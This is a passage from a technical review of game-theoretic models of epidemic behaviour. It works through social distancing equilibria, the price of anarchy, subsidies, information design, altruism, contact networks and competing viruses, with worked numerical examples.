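The infection dies out if β(1 − x) is less than γ, which requires x to be above 1 − γ/β. Let g₁ and g₀ be the gains from not complying, in the absence of infection, when the other person does and does not comply. At x = 1 − γ/β the average gain is (1 − γ/β)g₁ + (γ/β)g₀. Setting the logit share of compliers equal to 1 − γ/β and solving for σ gives the threshold:

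σ = ln[γ/(β − γ)] / [(1 − γ/β)g₁ + (γ/β)g₀]

The simulation uses β = 0.75 and γ = 0.45, so R0 is 1.67 and compliance must exceed 40 per cent. The threshold is ln(1.5)/0.24 = 1.69. Starting with 10 per cent infected and half complying, the infection died out at σ = 0.69 and persisted at σ = 4.69. The model's steady states are:

| Rationality σ | Share complying | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
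| 0.69 | 46% | 0 |
| 1.69 | 40% | 0 |
| 2.95 | 35% | 8% |
| 4.69 | 30% | 14% |
| 7.09 | 25% | 20% |
| Very high | Close to 0 | 40% |

The mathematics is right, but most of the effect already appears in the first row, where σ = 0. There the logit rule makes people choose between the two actions with equal probability, so half of them comply whatever the payoffs are. This halves transmission and reduces the reproduction number from 1.67 to 0.83. Such random choice would end any epidemic in this model with R0 below 2, and the threshold is positive only in that range. Even at the threshold, people choose the better action only 60 per cent of the time.

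A coin toss is also an arbitrary description of people who ignore payoffs. They might instead keep going out, as they did before the epidemic. If they complied one time in ten, the reproduction number would be 1.5 and the infection would persist. The result requires them to comply more than 40 per cent of the time, and to continue after the disease has gone.

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues had found the same condition in 2010 for gradual responses. In their model, the infection dies out if the share of people who are unprotected at zero prevalence is below γ/β. But they thought it reasonable to expect that nobody would stay protected if there were no infection, in which case the infection persists whenever R0 is above 1.

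Less rationality can also make matters worse. Suppose that susceptible people in the game of Satapathi and colleagues toss a coin, so that half of them distance and the transmission rate is 0.1125:

| Recovery rate γ | Prevalence in equilibrium | Prevalence if people toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 13% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 56% |

In the first two rows, fewer than half of susceptible people would distance out of self-interest, so deciding by coin toss increases distancing. In the last row, all of them would distance, so a coin toss halves the number who do. Randomness moves behaviour towards an even split, so it reduces infection only when self-interest would lead fewer than half of them to distance. This is true in Maitra and colleagues' first simulation, where the disease is too mild for rational people to take any precautions even when 40 per cent of the population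 is infected.

### When behaviour never settles

The second simulation of Maitra and colleagues concerns stability. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, R0 is 2.5, so tossing a coin cannot end the epidemic. The gains from not complying are now:

| | Other person complies | Other person does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody infected | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Everybody infected | −6.75 | −0.25 |

With these numbers, people are indifferent between complying and not complying when half of them comply and 20 per cent are infected. The epidemic is also steady at this point, so the point is a steady state under the logit rule for every σ. Maitra and colleagues prove that it is stable when σ is below 14 and unstable above that. In their simulations, the population settled at σ = 13.5 and oscillated at σ = 14.5. It also kept oscillating under replicator dynamics, where compliance averaged about 39 per cent and prevalence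 about 27 per cent after the first 600 units of time.

They attribute the instability to highly rational people reacting strongly to small differences in payoff, but the payoffs themselves also matter, because even very rational people settle down in the ordinary distancing game. Here, when infection is common, not complying lowers a person's payoff by 6.75 if the other person complies but by only 0.25 if the other person does not, so compliance becomes more attractive as it spreads. At the steady state, with prevalence held constant, each extra 10 percentage points of compliance increases its advantage by 0.03. A small rise in compliance therefore encourages more, until falling prevalence reverses the process.

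In the ordinary distancing game, the advantage of distancing at a given prevalence does not depend on how many others distance. Dulac's criterion therefore rules out permanent cycles under the logit rule too, at every level of rationality. Sustained oscillation requires something extra, such as a desire to act as others do.

The critical σ of 14 also depends on how often people reconsider. Maitra and colleagues assume that they do so once per unit of time. If people reconsidered a tenth as often, the critical σ would be 20. The oscillation under replicator dynamics would disappear if people imitated at less than two thirds of the assumed speed. Differences between logit and replicator dynamics at one speed therefore partly reflect how quickly people adjust.

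### Rewards for people who make mistakes

The best reason to use the logit rule is that it fits experiments. McKelvey and Palfrey, whom Park and colleagues cite, found that an equilibrium based on logit choices predicted behaviour in a range of laboratory games better than Nash equilibrium did. The best-fitting value of σ varied between experiments, so it would have to be estimated from data on the population in question.

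Park and colleagues use the rule, together with a wider family of noisy best responses, in an "epidemic population game". People choose among several strategies, and the safer ones cost more. A planner pays rewards for safer behaviour and adjusts them as the epidemic develops. The planner seeks the lowest endemic prevalence that a given budget allows, given that some people will choose badly whatever the rewards.

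The epidemic in this game is of the SIRS type, in which recovery gives temporary immunity. If births are ignored and immunity ends at a rate ω, endemic prevalence is

I = [ω/(ω + γ)](1 − γ/β)

where β is the average transmission rate that people's choices produce. This is the formula of Theodorakopoulos and colleagues with ω in place of u, since their protected state works like temporary immunity. As immunity becomes very short, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1 and the SIS result returns.

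The reward for each strategy includes a running adjustment multiplied by that strategy's transmission rate. When average transmission is above its target, part of the adjustment lowers the rewards for risky strategies relative to safe ones. The adjustment also responds to the current numbers of infected and recovered people. Park and colleagues prove that prevalence converges to its target whenever some people are infected at the start, and that spending does not exceed the budget in the long run.

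The proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the population moves towards the steady state. The function also gives an upper bound on prevalence along the way, which is useful because prevalence that starts below its endemic level can greatly overshoot it. The planner can change both the peak and the cost of controlling it by adjusting the rewards faster or more slowly.

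Park and colleagues show how to estimate the noise parameter from data. But their planner must also know how much of a burden each strategy places on people and how much transmission it causes, and must track the numbers of infected and recovered people. These requirements are hard to meet early in an outbreak, when controlling the peak matters most.

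## Individual choice compared with the social optimum

Equilibrium behaviour usually leaves more infection than would be best for everyone, because people deciding whether to distance do not count the infections they would pass on.

### The planner's problem

Economists measure this shortfall against the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets everybody's behaviour and wants the lowest total cost. In the two-action game a period of illness costs 1 and a period of distancing costs c, so the average cost per person per period is

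I + c(1 − h)(1 − I)

The planner chooses the going-out share h in each period to minimise the discounted sum of these costs, subject to the epidemic equation. An individual minimises a similar sum but takes prevalence as given, whereas the planner accounts for how h affects prevalence.

The price of anarchy is the average cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest average cost the planner can reach. It equals 1 when individual choices lead to that lowest cost.

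### The gap in the benchmark example

For very patient people (δ close to 1), only the long-run average cost matters, and the steady states can be compared by hand. Prevalence is constant when h(1 − I) = 1/R0, which means that a share 1 − I − 1/R0 of the population is distancing. The average cost is therefore

c(1 − 1/R0) + (1 − c)I

Each additional infected person adds 1 to the cost of illness and removes c from the cost of distancing. Since c is below 1, the planner wants prevalence to be as low as possible. With the benchmark numbers (c = 0.5 and R0 = 2.7), the outcomes are:

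| | Prevalence | Share of susceptible people going out | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody distances | 63% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Equilibrium | 37% | 59% | 0.50 |
| Planner | Close to 0 | 37% | 0.315 |

The equilibrium cost is exactly c, because people at the indifference prevalence do no better than if they distanced permanently.

The planner holds h at or just below 1/R0. Each case then infects at most one other person on average, even when almost everybody is susceptible, so prevalence falls towards zero. Distancing has to continue because the infection would otherwise return, and the continued distancing costs c(1 − 1/R0) per period.

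Dividing the equilibrium cost c by the planner's cost c(1 − 1/R0) gives a price of anarchy of 1/(1 − 1/R0), or 1.59 in the benchmark. Toxvaerd does not state this ratio, but it follows from the paper's steady-state costs, which are c(β + ρ)/β in equilibrium and c(β + ρ − γ)/β under the planner, where ρ is the discount rate. The ratio of these costs approaches 1/(1 − 1/R0) as ρ approaches zero.

The ratio does not depend on the cost of distancing, c, as long as some people distance in equilibrium. If c is above 1 − 1/R0, nobody does, and the ratio is 1/c. The same ratio can correspond to very different shares of the possible saving. If c were 0.05, the equilibrium cost would be 0.05 and the planner's 0.0315, while the cost without any distancing would still be 0.63. People acting in their own interest would achieve 97 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 41 per cent in the benchmark.

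The difference between the two costs is largest when R0 = 1/(1 − c), the threshold above which people start distancing. When the precaution's cost c is small, this threshold is just above 1. Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease*, which models consumers and producers of prevention. The external benefit of one more person's prevention peaks when a disease is just transmissible enough to persist.

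### How far the calculation can be trusted

The comparison leaves out the loss from moving from one steady state to the other, but this loss is small. If everyone in the benchmark equilibrium distanced for ten periods, prevalence would fall from 37 to 1 per cent, and the average person would lose about 0.6 more over those periods than in equilibrium. Holding prevalence at 1 per cent would then save 0.18 per period and make up for this extra loss in three or four periods.

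The formula also assumes that distancing gives perfect protection. In the example of Satapathi and colleagues with γ = 0.05, distancing only halves the risk, and everybody already distances in equilibrium, so a planner who could direct only susceptible people could not increase distancing any further. The assumption that people are identical matters too, because a planner might want some groups to distance more than others.

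A more basic problem is that infection never quite reaches zero in an infinite population, so the planner can never stop distancing. In a population of a million, 36 periods of universal distancing would bring the expected number of infected people below one. If the infection then died out and nobody brought it back, costs would fall to zero permanently. The price of anarchy would then have no upper limit, so 1.59 is best read as the price of anarchy when eradication is impossible.

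### What an infection costs society

A planner with δ below 1 accepts some infection. Solving the planner's problem the same way as the individual's gives a steady-state loss of (1 − c)/(1 − δ) from one more infection. The individual's loss is (1 − c)/(1 − δ + δγ). With δ = 0.99, these losses are 50 and 1.63, respectively.

The planner's loss doesn't include the recovery rate γ because the planner counts the whole chain of infections, whereas individuals count only their own illness. A patient recovers after a few periods, but in a steady state each case causes one new case, so the chain continues.

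| Discount factor δ | Planner's prevalence | Equilibrium prevalence | Ratio of average costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 38% | 1.58 |
| 0.95 | 6% | 44% | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 51% | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 63% | 1.34 |

Toxvaerd shows that the planner and individuals follow threshold rules that differ only in their thresholds. With δ = 0.99, the planner's choice differs from individuals' only when prevalence is between 1 and 38 per cent. In a new outbreak, government action is therefore most useful early, while people still consider the risk too low to act on.

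If nobody recovers, the two losses are equal and the equilibrium is optimal, as in Olson and Reluga's game. People who recover become susceptible again and can benefit from other people's caution.

Rowthorn and Toxvaerd (2020), in *The Optimal Control of Infectious Diseases via Prevention and Treatment*, divide the gap into the ordinary externality and a "smallness effect", which arises because an individual has to take prevalence as given while the planner can control it. They also prove that a planner who discounts the future never eradicates the disease by prevention alone, because prevention brings almost no benefit once infection is very rare.

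### Subsidies and taxes

A government cannot usually dictate how often people go out, but it can change what they gain from doing so. Economists model this as a leader–follower game, in which the government announces a policy and people then settle into the resulting equilibrium. The government therefore has to predict that equilibrium before it chooses a policy.

Rowthorn and Toxvaerd find two schemes that would lead self-interested people to the planner's outcome. One subsidises prevention and treatment by amounts that vary with the state of the epidemic. The other taxes people while they are infected or, equivalently, pays a bonus to the healthy.

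The subsidy or tax needed can be very large. To bring prevalence in the benchmark down to 1 per cent, the government would have to cover about 95 per cent of the cost of distancing for everyone who distances. An equal charge on everybody to fund this would be about 0.29 per person per period, though most people would get the money back as subsidies. A tax on the infected would have to be about 18 times the harm of the illness. It would also punish people for bad luck and give them a strong reason to hide an infection.

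A subsidy that reaches only some people may not lower prevalence in the long run. In the benchmark equilibrium, 26 per cent of the population is distancing at any one time. If the government pays a fifth of the population to distance permanently, prevalence begins to fall and going out becomes the better choice for everyone else. Enough of them then stop distancing to bring prevalence back to 37 per cent. Toxvaerd warns more generally of this crowding out and suggests subsidising treatment instead.

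Treatment has the opposite effect on other people's incentives. A cure is worth more when reinfection is unlikely, so treating some patients makes treatment more worthwhile for the rest. Rowthorn and Toxvaerd show that this can produce two steady states, one with low prevalence in which every infected person receives treatment and one with high prevalence in which none does. The planner's best target can depend on the initial prevalence.

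Making exposure safer may also do little to help people in equilibrium. *Rational Disinhibition and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2019) considers pre-exposure prophylaxis, drugs that healthy people take to lower their risk of catching HIV. In the benchmark SIS game, a measure that cut transmission by a fifth would raise equilibrium prevalence from 37 to 46 per cent, because people would go out more. The average cost for very patient people would stay at 0.5, while the planner's cost would fall from 0.315 to 0.27. The 2010 paper concludes that such measures lower steady-state welfare, but with little discounting the loss is tiny. People also gain while prevalence is rising to its new level, since they can go out freely, so the overall effect could be positive.

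### Restricting infected people

The planner considered so far directs only susceptible people. In Guo and Laurière's version of the game, the risk of going out depends on how many people are infected but not on what those people do. If infected people can reduce transmission by staying at home, the planner can isolate them instead, at a much lower cost. Keeping enough susceptible people at home costs c(1 − 1/R0) per period even when hardly anyone is infected, whereas the cost of isolating infected people falls as their number falls.

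Bethune and Korinek (2020), in *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*, analyse an SIS model of this kind. In equilibrium, only susceptible people distance, and the prevalence of a severe disease with an R0 of 2.5 settles at about 20 per cent. A social planner isolates the infected almost completely and drives prevalence towards zero, while healthy people soon return to nearly normal life. For a disease about as mild as a cold, the planner does this only if fewer than about 16 per cent of people are infected at the start. Above that level, the burden of eradication outweighs its benefits, and the planner accepts prevalence slightly below the equilibrium level.

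Bethune and Korinek also derive taxes that would produce the planner's outcome. Each scheme taxes the activity of infected people and must also correct the behaviour of susceptible people, through a tax on their activity, a penalty for becoming infected or a charge for being infected. They intend the schemes mainly as ways of understanding the externality, not as practical advice.

One estimate of the externality comes from an SIR model of COVID-19 in the United States. When 1 per cent of the population is infected, an additional infection costs about $80,000 from a private point of view and $286,000 from the planner's. The planner's figure roughly doubles if nobody can tell who is infected, because everyone then has to reduce their activity to contain the disease. These estimates date from April 2020 and depend on what was known about the disease then.

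In a related result for SIR epidemics, Cho proves that before the final date, infected people always make more contacts in equilibrium than would be best for the population. In most of Cho's simulations, the optimum is for infected people to have no contacts while everyone else lives normally. When 70 per cent of people are infected at the start, it is better to isolate the susceptible first, then the infected once there are fewer of them.

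Cho then adds a penalty for moving people away from their preferred behaviour. If the penalty is too large for the planner to restrict infected people throughout the epidemic, the planner should concentrate restrictions after the peak, when susceptible people are becoming more active and there are fewer infected people to restrict. Elie, Hubert and Turinici (2020), in *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19*, also find that individual and optimal behaviour diverge after the peak of an SIR epidemic, while the infection is still spreading widely. In their simulations the two also diverge before the peak, because individuals fear infection.

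Cho reports losses from selfish behaviour of about 11 per cent for very contagious diseases and up to 45 per cent for diseases with slow recovery. These figures are not comparable with the ratio of 1.59 in the SIS game, because Cho divides total utilities instead of costs, and a ratio of utilities depends on where zero utility is set. In the benchmark SIS game, the ratio is 1.37 if a healthy person who goes out has a utility of 1 per period and 1.02 if that utility is 10, although behaviour and infection are the same in both cases.

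### Choosing what people know

When people do not know whether they are infected, a health agency can influence them through the information it provides. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The agency commits to a rule for sending signals, and people who know the rule use the signals to work out how likely they are to be infected.

*Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* (Maitra, Hota and Paré, 2024) looks for the signalling rule that minimises infection. The signals work as in the earlier model by Hota and colleagues, where some healthy people receive false warnings. Under certain assumptions, prevalence is lowest when false warnings are as common as they can be without leading infected people to ignore the warnings they receive.

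In the earlier example in which protection costs 15, it halves the risk of infection and γ is 0.06. The transmission rate is 0.15 from infected people who take precautions and 0.3 from those who don't. Solving the model for three signalling rules gives:

| Healthy people who receive a warning | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| About half | 47% |
| All | 59% |

Warning everybody is the same as giving no information, and it works hardly better than telling everyone the truth.

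The rule that minimises infection is not necessarily good for people, because false warnings place the burden of protection on healthy people. In this example, adding up the model's costs gives an average of 11.9 when the agency tells the truth and 13.2 when it uses the infection-minimising rule. An agency that cared about total welfare would therefore prefer telling the truth to using that rule.

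Maitra and colleagues also let the rule change over time. In their simulations, a changing rule keeps infection lower than the best fixed rule does, but the advantage shrinks as the epidemic approaches its steady state. Hota and colleagues describe modeling forward-looking people as an open problem.

### Altruism and the behaviour of the infected

A selfish infected person has no reason to stay at home, but a slightly altruistic one might. In *The theory of epidemics with altruism*, Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues (2026) add a weight χ that each person gives to the costs of every other person. A person with χ = 0 is selfish, and one with χ = 1 cares about everyone equally.

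An ordinary mean-field game cannot represent this concern for others, because one person's effect on the epidemic is zero. Lynch and colleagues start with a population of N people, in which one person's effect on the epidemic is proportional to 1/N. The number of people affected is proportional to N, so the total effect on others stays finite and nonzero as N grows. They find the equilibrium before letting N go to infinity.

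The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, infected people isolate strongly enough to suppress the disease, and susceptible people live almost normally. In the other, infected people carry on much as usual, susceptible people distance moderately, and most of the population catches the disease. Let χ be the weight people give to another person's welfare relative to their own. With an R0 of 3 and one person in 100,000 infected at the start, suppression is an equilibrium even when χ is about 1/100,000. A rough explanation is that if the epidemic would eventually reach most people, each initial case leads to about 100,000 later ones, so even a very small concern for each of those people is substantial in total.

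Such weak altruism makes suppression possible but does not guarantee it, because the worse equilibrium also exists until χ reaches about 0.07. People may therefore need some way to coordinate on the better one. Infected people must also know that they are infected. Lynch and colleagues calculate that isolation by people with symptoms can suppress the disease on its own only if at least 1 − 1/R0 of infections cause symptoms, or two thirds when R0 is 3. Below that share, the altruism needed is typically several orders of magnitude greater.

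Avoiding contact is not always considerate, because some contacts also benefit the other person. Toxvaerd's *Contacts, Altruism and Competing Externalities* distinguishes these essential contacts from incidental ones. In equilibrium, partially altruistic people have too much exposure through incidental contacts but too little through essential ones.

Lynch and colleagues' model differs from an SIS epidemic in ways that matter for the threshold. In their model, recovery brings lasting immunity, a perfect vaccine arrives after about 100 times the length of an illness, and people can act while the disease is still very rare. In an endemic SIS steady state, many of the people a patient might infect would soon catch the disease from someone else.

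For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that infected people in the benchmark steady state could prevent all transmission by isolating, which would lower their own payoff by 0.5 per period. An infected person who goes out infects 0.3 others per period on average. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, each additional infection leads to about 5.7 periods of illness across the population before its effect dies away. The net loss is about 4.5 after subtracting the distancing that ill people no longer do. Isolation therefore spares others a loss of 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 per period, and it is worthwhile only for someone whose χ is above 0.37.

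If distancing cost only 0.05, prevalence would be about 2 per cent and the threshold would fall to about 0.001, still roughly 100 times the lowest threshold that Lynch and colleagues found. Weak altruism is thus most likely to lead infected people to isolate when the disease is rare, and it may have little effect once an infection that is costly to avoid has become endemic.

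## Populations whose members differ, contact networks and competing infections

People differ in how much they lose by distancing, how many others they meet and whom they meet. In the basic game everyone has the same indifference prevalence, but when people differ there may be several.

### Two groups that mix evenly

In the first case, people differ only in their cost of distancing. In the myopic example, an infection causes a loss of 80, distancing halves the risk, β is 0.15 and γ is 0.1. With a distancing cost of 1 a day for everyone, prevalence settled at 16.7 per cent. If the cost is instead 0.5 for half of the population and 1.5 for the other half, the indifference prevalence is 8.3 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second.

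Both groups face the same risk because everyone mixes with everyone. At any prevalence between the two thresholds, the low-cost group distances and the high-cost group does not. With that behaviour, the epidemic equations give a prevalence of 10.1 per cent, which lies between the thresholds, so the behaviour is an equilibrium.

| Population | Prevalence | Daily loss of a susceptible low-cost person | Daily loss of a susceptible high-cost person |
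|---|---|---|---|
| All low-cost | 8.3% | 1.0 | – |
| Half and half | 10.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All high-cost | 25% | – | 3.0 |

The high-cost group gains most from the mixture. Its members never distance, yet their expected loss is less than half what it would be in a population made up only of people like them. The cautious group is only slightly worse off for mixing with them.

The equilibrium is still unique, because a higher prevalence can only make more people distance. But nobody in this example is indifferent, because prevalence no longer equals anyone's threshold. If costs varied smoothly across the population, only people whose threshold equals the prevalence would be indifferent. The equilibrium would then no longer require identical people to split between two actions, which is an odd feature of the basic game.

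### Groups that mainly meet each other

Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on whom people meet. Reluga's *An SIS epidemiology game with two subpopulations* (2009) considers two groups of equal size whose members can invest only in daily prevention, such as hygiene. It shows that multiple equilibria may exist under disassortative mixing, meaning that people mostly meet members of the other group.

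The extreme case is an infection that passes only between the groups, as some sexually transmitted infections nearly do between men and women. With the numbers above and a distancing cost of 1 for everybody, a person distances when prevalence in the *other* group is above 16.7 per cent. There are three endemic equilibria, two of which are mirror images:

| Equilibrium | Prevalence in group 1 | Prevalence in group 2 | Susceptible people distancing in group 1 | Susceptible people distancing in group 2 |
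|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40% | 40% |
| Group 1 cautious | 13.3% | 16.7% | 77% | 0 |
| Group 2 cautious | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0 | 77% |

Caution in group 1 lowers infection there, which makes it safe for group 2 to go out. Group 2's infections then give group 1 a reason to stay cautious. A susceptible member of group 1 loses 2 a day, the same as in the equal equilibrium, while a susceptible member of group 2 loses only 1.6. Only group 2, which takes no precautions, benefits from the arrangement.

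For two otherwise identical groups of equal size, the algebra gives several equilibria exactly when more than half of all contacts are between groups, provided that a single population would distance partially. If people mainly meet their own group, the only equilibrium is the one in which both groups distance equally.

The equal equilibrium is also unstable in the extreme case if behaviour spreads by imitation within each group. When group 1 becomes slightly more cautious, infection there falls, group 2 relaxes, infection in group 2 rises, and group 1 becomes even more cautious. The unequal equilibria are stable only if people imitate at less than about 63 per cent of the speed in the original replicator equation. At the original speed no steady state is stable, so the two groups would keep oscillating, but in a single population the oscillations always die away.

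### People with different numbers of contacts

In a contact network, each person is a node, and their degree, d, is the number of people they can infect or be infected by. Because tracking every link in a large network is impractical, Satapathi and Hota use a degree-based mean-field approximation, which treats people with the same degree as alike and their contacts as random draws from the network.

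A random contact is not a random person. Someone with four contacts is at the end of four links, so they are four times as likely to be the contact drawn as someone with one. If m_d is the share of people with degree d, d̄ is the average degree and I_d is the prevalence among people with degree d, then the chance that a random contact passes on the infection is

Θ = Σ (d m_d/d̄) βI_d

A person with d contacts who goes out has a risk of dΘ. Prevalence among such people follows

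dI_d/dt = [h_d + α(1 − h_d)]dΘ(1 − I_d) − γI_d

where h_d is their going-out share. As in the basic game, β assumes that infected people take precautions.

The decision works as before, with dΘ in place of βI, so distancing is better when

Θ > c/[L(1 − α)d]

Someone with twice as many contacts starts distancing when the risk per contact is half as high. At any Θ, there is therefore a threshold number of contacts above which people distance and below which they go out. Only people with exactly that number of contacts can be indifferent between the two.

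An endemic equilibrium exists if (β/γ) times the average of d², divided by d̄, is greater than 1. The square arises because people with many contacts are both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more others. Satapathi and Hota prove that there is then exactly one endemic equilibrium. A short way to see this is to solve for the steady state and divide by Θ, which gives

1 = Σ (d m_d/d̄) βs_d d/(γ + s_d dΘ)

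where s_d = h_d + α(1 − h_d). As Θ rises, every term on the right falls, and more distancing makes the terms fall further. Only one value of Θ can balance the equation.

This argument requires everyone to face the same Θ. The approximation guarantees this by assuming that a person's number of contacts is unrelated to who those contacts are. It therefore rules out the disassortative mixing that produced several equilibria in the two-group game. Satapathi and Hota prove that the equilibrium exists and is unique, but their evidence that the population reaches it comes from simulations.

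In one of their examples, people have one, two, three or four contacts in equal numbers, with α = 0.5, β = 0.6, γ = 0.3 and L = 20. Solving the equations gives the following prevalence:

| Number of contacts | If nobody distances | Equilibrium with c = 10 | Equilibrium with c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| 2 | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| 3 | 83% | 68% | 67% |
| 4 | 87% | 74% | 73% |
| Everyone | 77% | 69% | 64% |

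With c = 10, people with three or four contacts distance and the rest do not. Someone with four contacts who distances is infected as often as someone with two who does not. With c = 8, about 91 per cent of susceptible people with two contacts also distance, and Θ settles at their threshold of 0.4. People with a single contact do not distance in either case, but they too benefit when c is lower.

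In the basic game, prevalence stayed the same over a wide range of recovery rates. Here Θ levels off in the same way, one degree at a time. As recovery slows, Θ stays at one group's threshold until everyone in that group is distancing, then rises to the threshold of people with fewer contacts.

Satapathi and Hota also compared three networks, each with an average of 10.5 contacts per person. Prevalence was highest when most people had close to the average number, lower when every number from 1 to 20 was equally common, and lowest when people had either 1–2 or 19–20 contacts. This is probably because each extra contact matters less to someone who is already infected much of the time, while people with one or two contacts often escape infection. In other simulations, adding people with many contacts lowered prevalence when those people were much less infectious than the rest.

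The conclusion that well-connected people distance first assumes that everyone has the same cost of distancing. This assumption suits masks better than staying at home, since a person with many contacts gives up more company by staying at home. If the cost rose in proportion to d, the d on each side would cancel and everybody would have the same threshold. Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo (2025), in *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks*, find that this assumption also matters for far-sighted people in an SIR epidemic. They compared networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. When the cost of effort did not depend on that number, people with more contacts made a greater and longer effort. When each lost contact added to the cost, effort was substantial at around six contacts. It was weaker with fewer contacts because the epidemic was too mild to justify much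 effort, and weaker with more because the cost was too high.

### Protection chosen once

Some precautions are more like a one-time purchase than a daily habit. In *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks*, Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues (2014) study computers whose owners decide once whether to buy antivirus software. The software costs C and prevents all infection. An owner who doesn't buy it loses H times the long-run probability that the computer is infected.

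In a fully connected network of N computers, suppose that n are unprotected, and let τ be the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate. Each unprotected computer is infected with probability

v(n) = 1 − 1/[τ(n − 1)]

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. Protected computers drop out of the epidemic and leave behind a smaller fully connected network. The cost of staying unprotected therefore depends only on how many others do the same, as the time it takes to drive down a road depends on how many others choose it. Game theorists call this a congestion game.

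Every congestion game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any player who switches. Here it is

Φ(n) = C(N − n) + H[v(2) + v(3) + … + v(n)]

If one owner gives up protection and the number unprotected rises from n − 1 to n, Φ changes by Hv(n) − C, which is also the change in that owner's cost. So any switch that lowers the switching owner's cost lowers Φ by the same amount. Since Φ cannot keep falling forever, owners who make such switches one at a time must reach an equilibrium. Trajanovski and colleagues use this property to show that a simple learning rule also reaches an equilibrium, even though each computer uses only its own costs.

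At the equilibrium, the last owner to stay unprotected has an infection probability just below C/H. With 100 computers, τ = 0.03 and C equal to half of H, 67 owners stay unprotected and each of their computers is infected about half of the time. Total cost is lowest when only 34 stay unprotected, which is too few for the infection to persist, and the equilibrium costs 1.50 times as much.

These results agree closely with the repeated game for patient people. At the benchmark values of τN = 2.7 and C/H = 0.5, about 74 per cent of a large population stays unprotected, and these people are infected half of the time. Overall prevalence is therefore 37 per cent, the same as when people can reconsider every day. Trajanovski and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the price of anarchy. As the population grows, the bound approaches 1/(1 − 1/R0), with R0 taken as τN, which is the same formula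 as in the repeated game. The two models differ in who falls ill, because here the same 26 per cent stay healthy permanently while the others are infected repeatedly.

On other networks, the outcome depends on which nodes invest in protection, not only on how many. Trajanovski and colleagues show that a bipartite network, whose two sides connect only to each other, can have several equilibria. The two sides often have similar numbers of investors, but the numbers can also be very different. With 50 nodes on each side, τ = 0.06 and C half of H, one equilibrium has 34 investors on one side and none on the other. As in the two-group distancing game, this happens because protection on one side makes protection on the other unnecessary.

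### Two competing viruses

People often face more than one infection at a time. Catalano, Paarporn and Gracy (2025), in *Game-theoretic Social Distancing in Competitive Bi-Virus SIS Epidemics*, consider two viruses that cannot infect the same person at once. Suppose that mixing while ill brings enough disapproval or punishment that everyone infected with either virus distances. With β₁ and β₂ as the transmission rates when infected people are careful, the equations are

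dI₁/dt = I₁[gβ₁(1 − I₁ − I₂) − γ₁]

dI₂/dt = I₂[gβ₂(1 − I₁ − I₂) − γ₂]

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[c − 2(r₁I₁ + r₂I₂)]

Here g = h + α(1 − h) is the average risk of susceptible people relative to normal. The numbers r₁ and r₂ measure how dangerous people believe each virus to be, which may differ from the true risk. The factor of 2 appears because the perceived risk enters the model twice, as a reward for distancing and as a penalty for going out.

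If only virus 1 survives, the possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game, with an indifference prevalence of c/(2r₁). Both viruses can survive only if the square bracket in each one's equation is zero, which means gβ₁(1 − I₁ − I₂) = γ₁ and gβ₂(1 − I₁ − I₂) = γ₂. These conditions can both hold only if β₁/γ₁ = β₂/γ₂, so the viruses must have exactly equal reproduction numbers. This requirement does not depend on how dangerous people think the viruses are.

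If the two viruses have equal reproduction numbers, there is a line of equilibria with different mixtures of the two, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. When some susceptible people distance and others don't, r₁I₁ + r₂I₂ must equal c/2. Total infection is therefore lower when more of it comes from the virus that people fear more.

Otherwise, distancing by susceptible people can't change which virus wins. Some of the published proofs cover only starting points near the equilibrium, but a short calculation covers the rest. Writing R₁ and R₂ for β₁/γ₁ and β₂/γ₂, the equations give

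d/dt[(ln I₁)/γ₁ − (ln I₂)/γ₂] = g(1 − I₁ − I₂)(R₁ − R₂)

If R₁ is greater than R₂, the quantity in square brackets on the left grows without limit. Since I₁ cannot exceed 1, I₂ must go to zero. Distancing makes g smaller, which slows this process but cannot reverse it. In one simulation in *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model*, the weaker virus initially infects 80 per cent of the population and the stronger one 10 per cent. The weaker virus still dies out, and the stronger one settles at 56 per cent.

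The behaviour of infected people, however, can change which virus wins. The 2026 paper also lets the cost of mixing while ill differ between the viruses. Suppose the two viruses have reproduction numbers of 3 and 2 when infected people behave normally, and distancing halves transmission. If people stay at home with the first virus but go to work with the second, the effective reproduction numbers become 1.5 and 2, and the second virus wins. A disease that people consider harmless may therefore displace a more contagious one that they take seriously.

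The conclusion that two viruses can coexist only if their reproduction numbers are equal also assumes that distancing works equally well against both. Suppose distancing removes 80 per cent of the risk from a virus with a reproduction number of 3, but only 20 per cent of the risk from one with a reproduction number of 2. When half of susceptible people distance, both effective numbers are 1.8 and the viruses can coexist. If the first virus becomes more common, more people distance, which reduces its spread more than the other's. Linearising the equations confirms that this coexistence can be stable when recovery rates are equal and the cost of distancing is suitable. Masks and hygiene work better against some infections than others, so coexistence may be less of a coincidence than the published result suggests.

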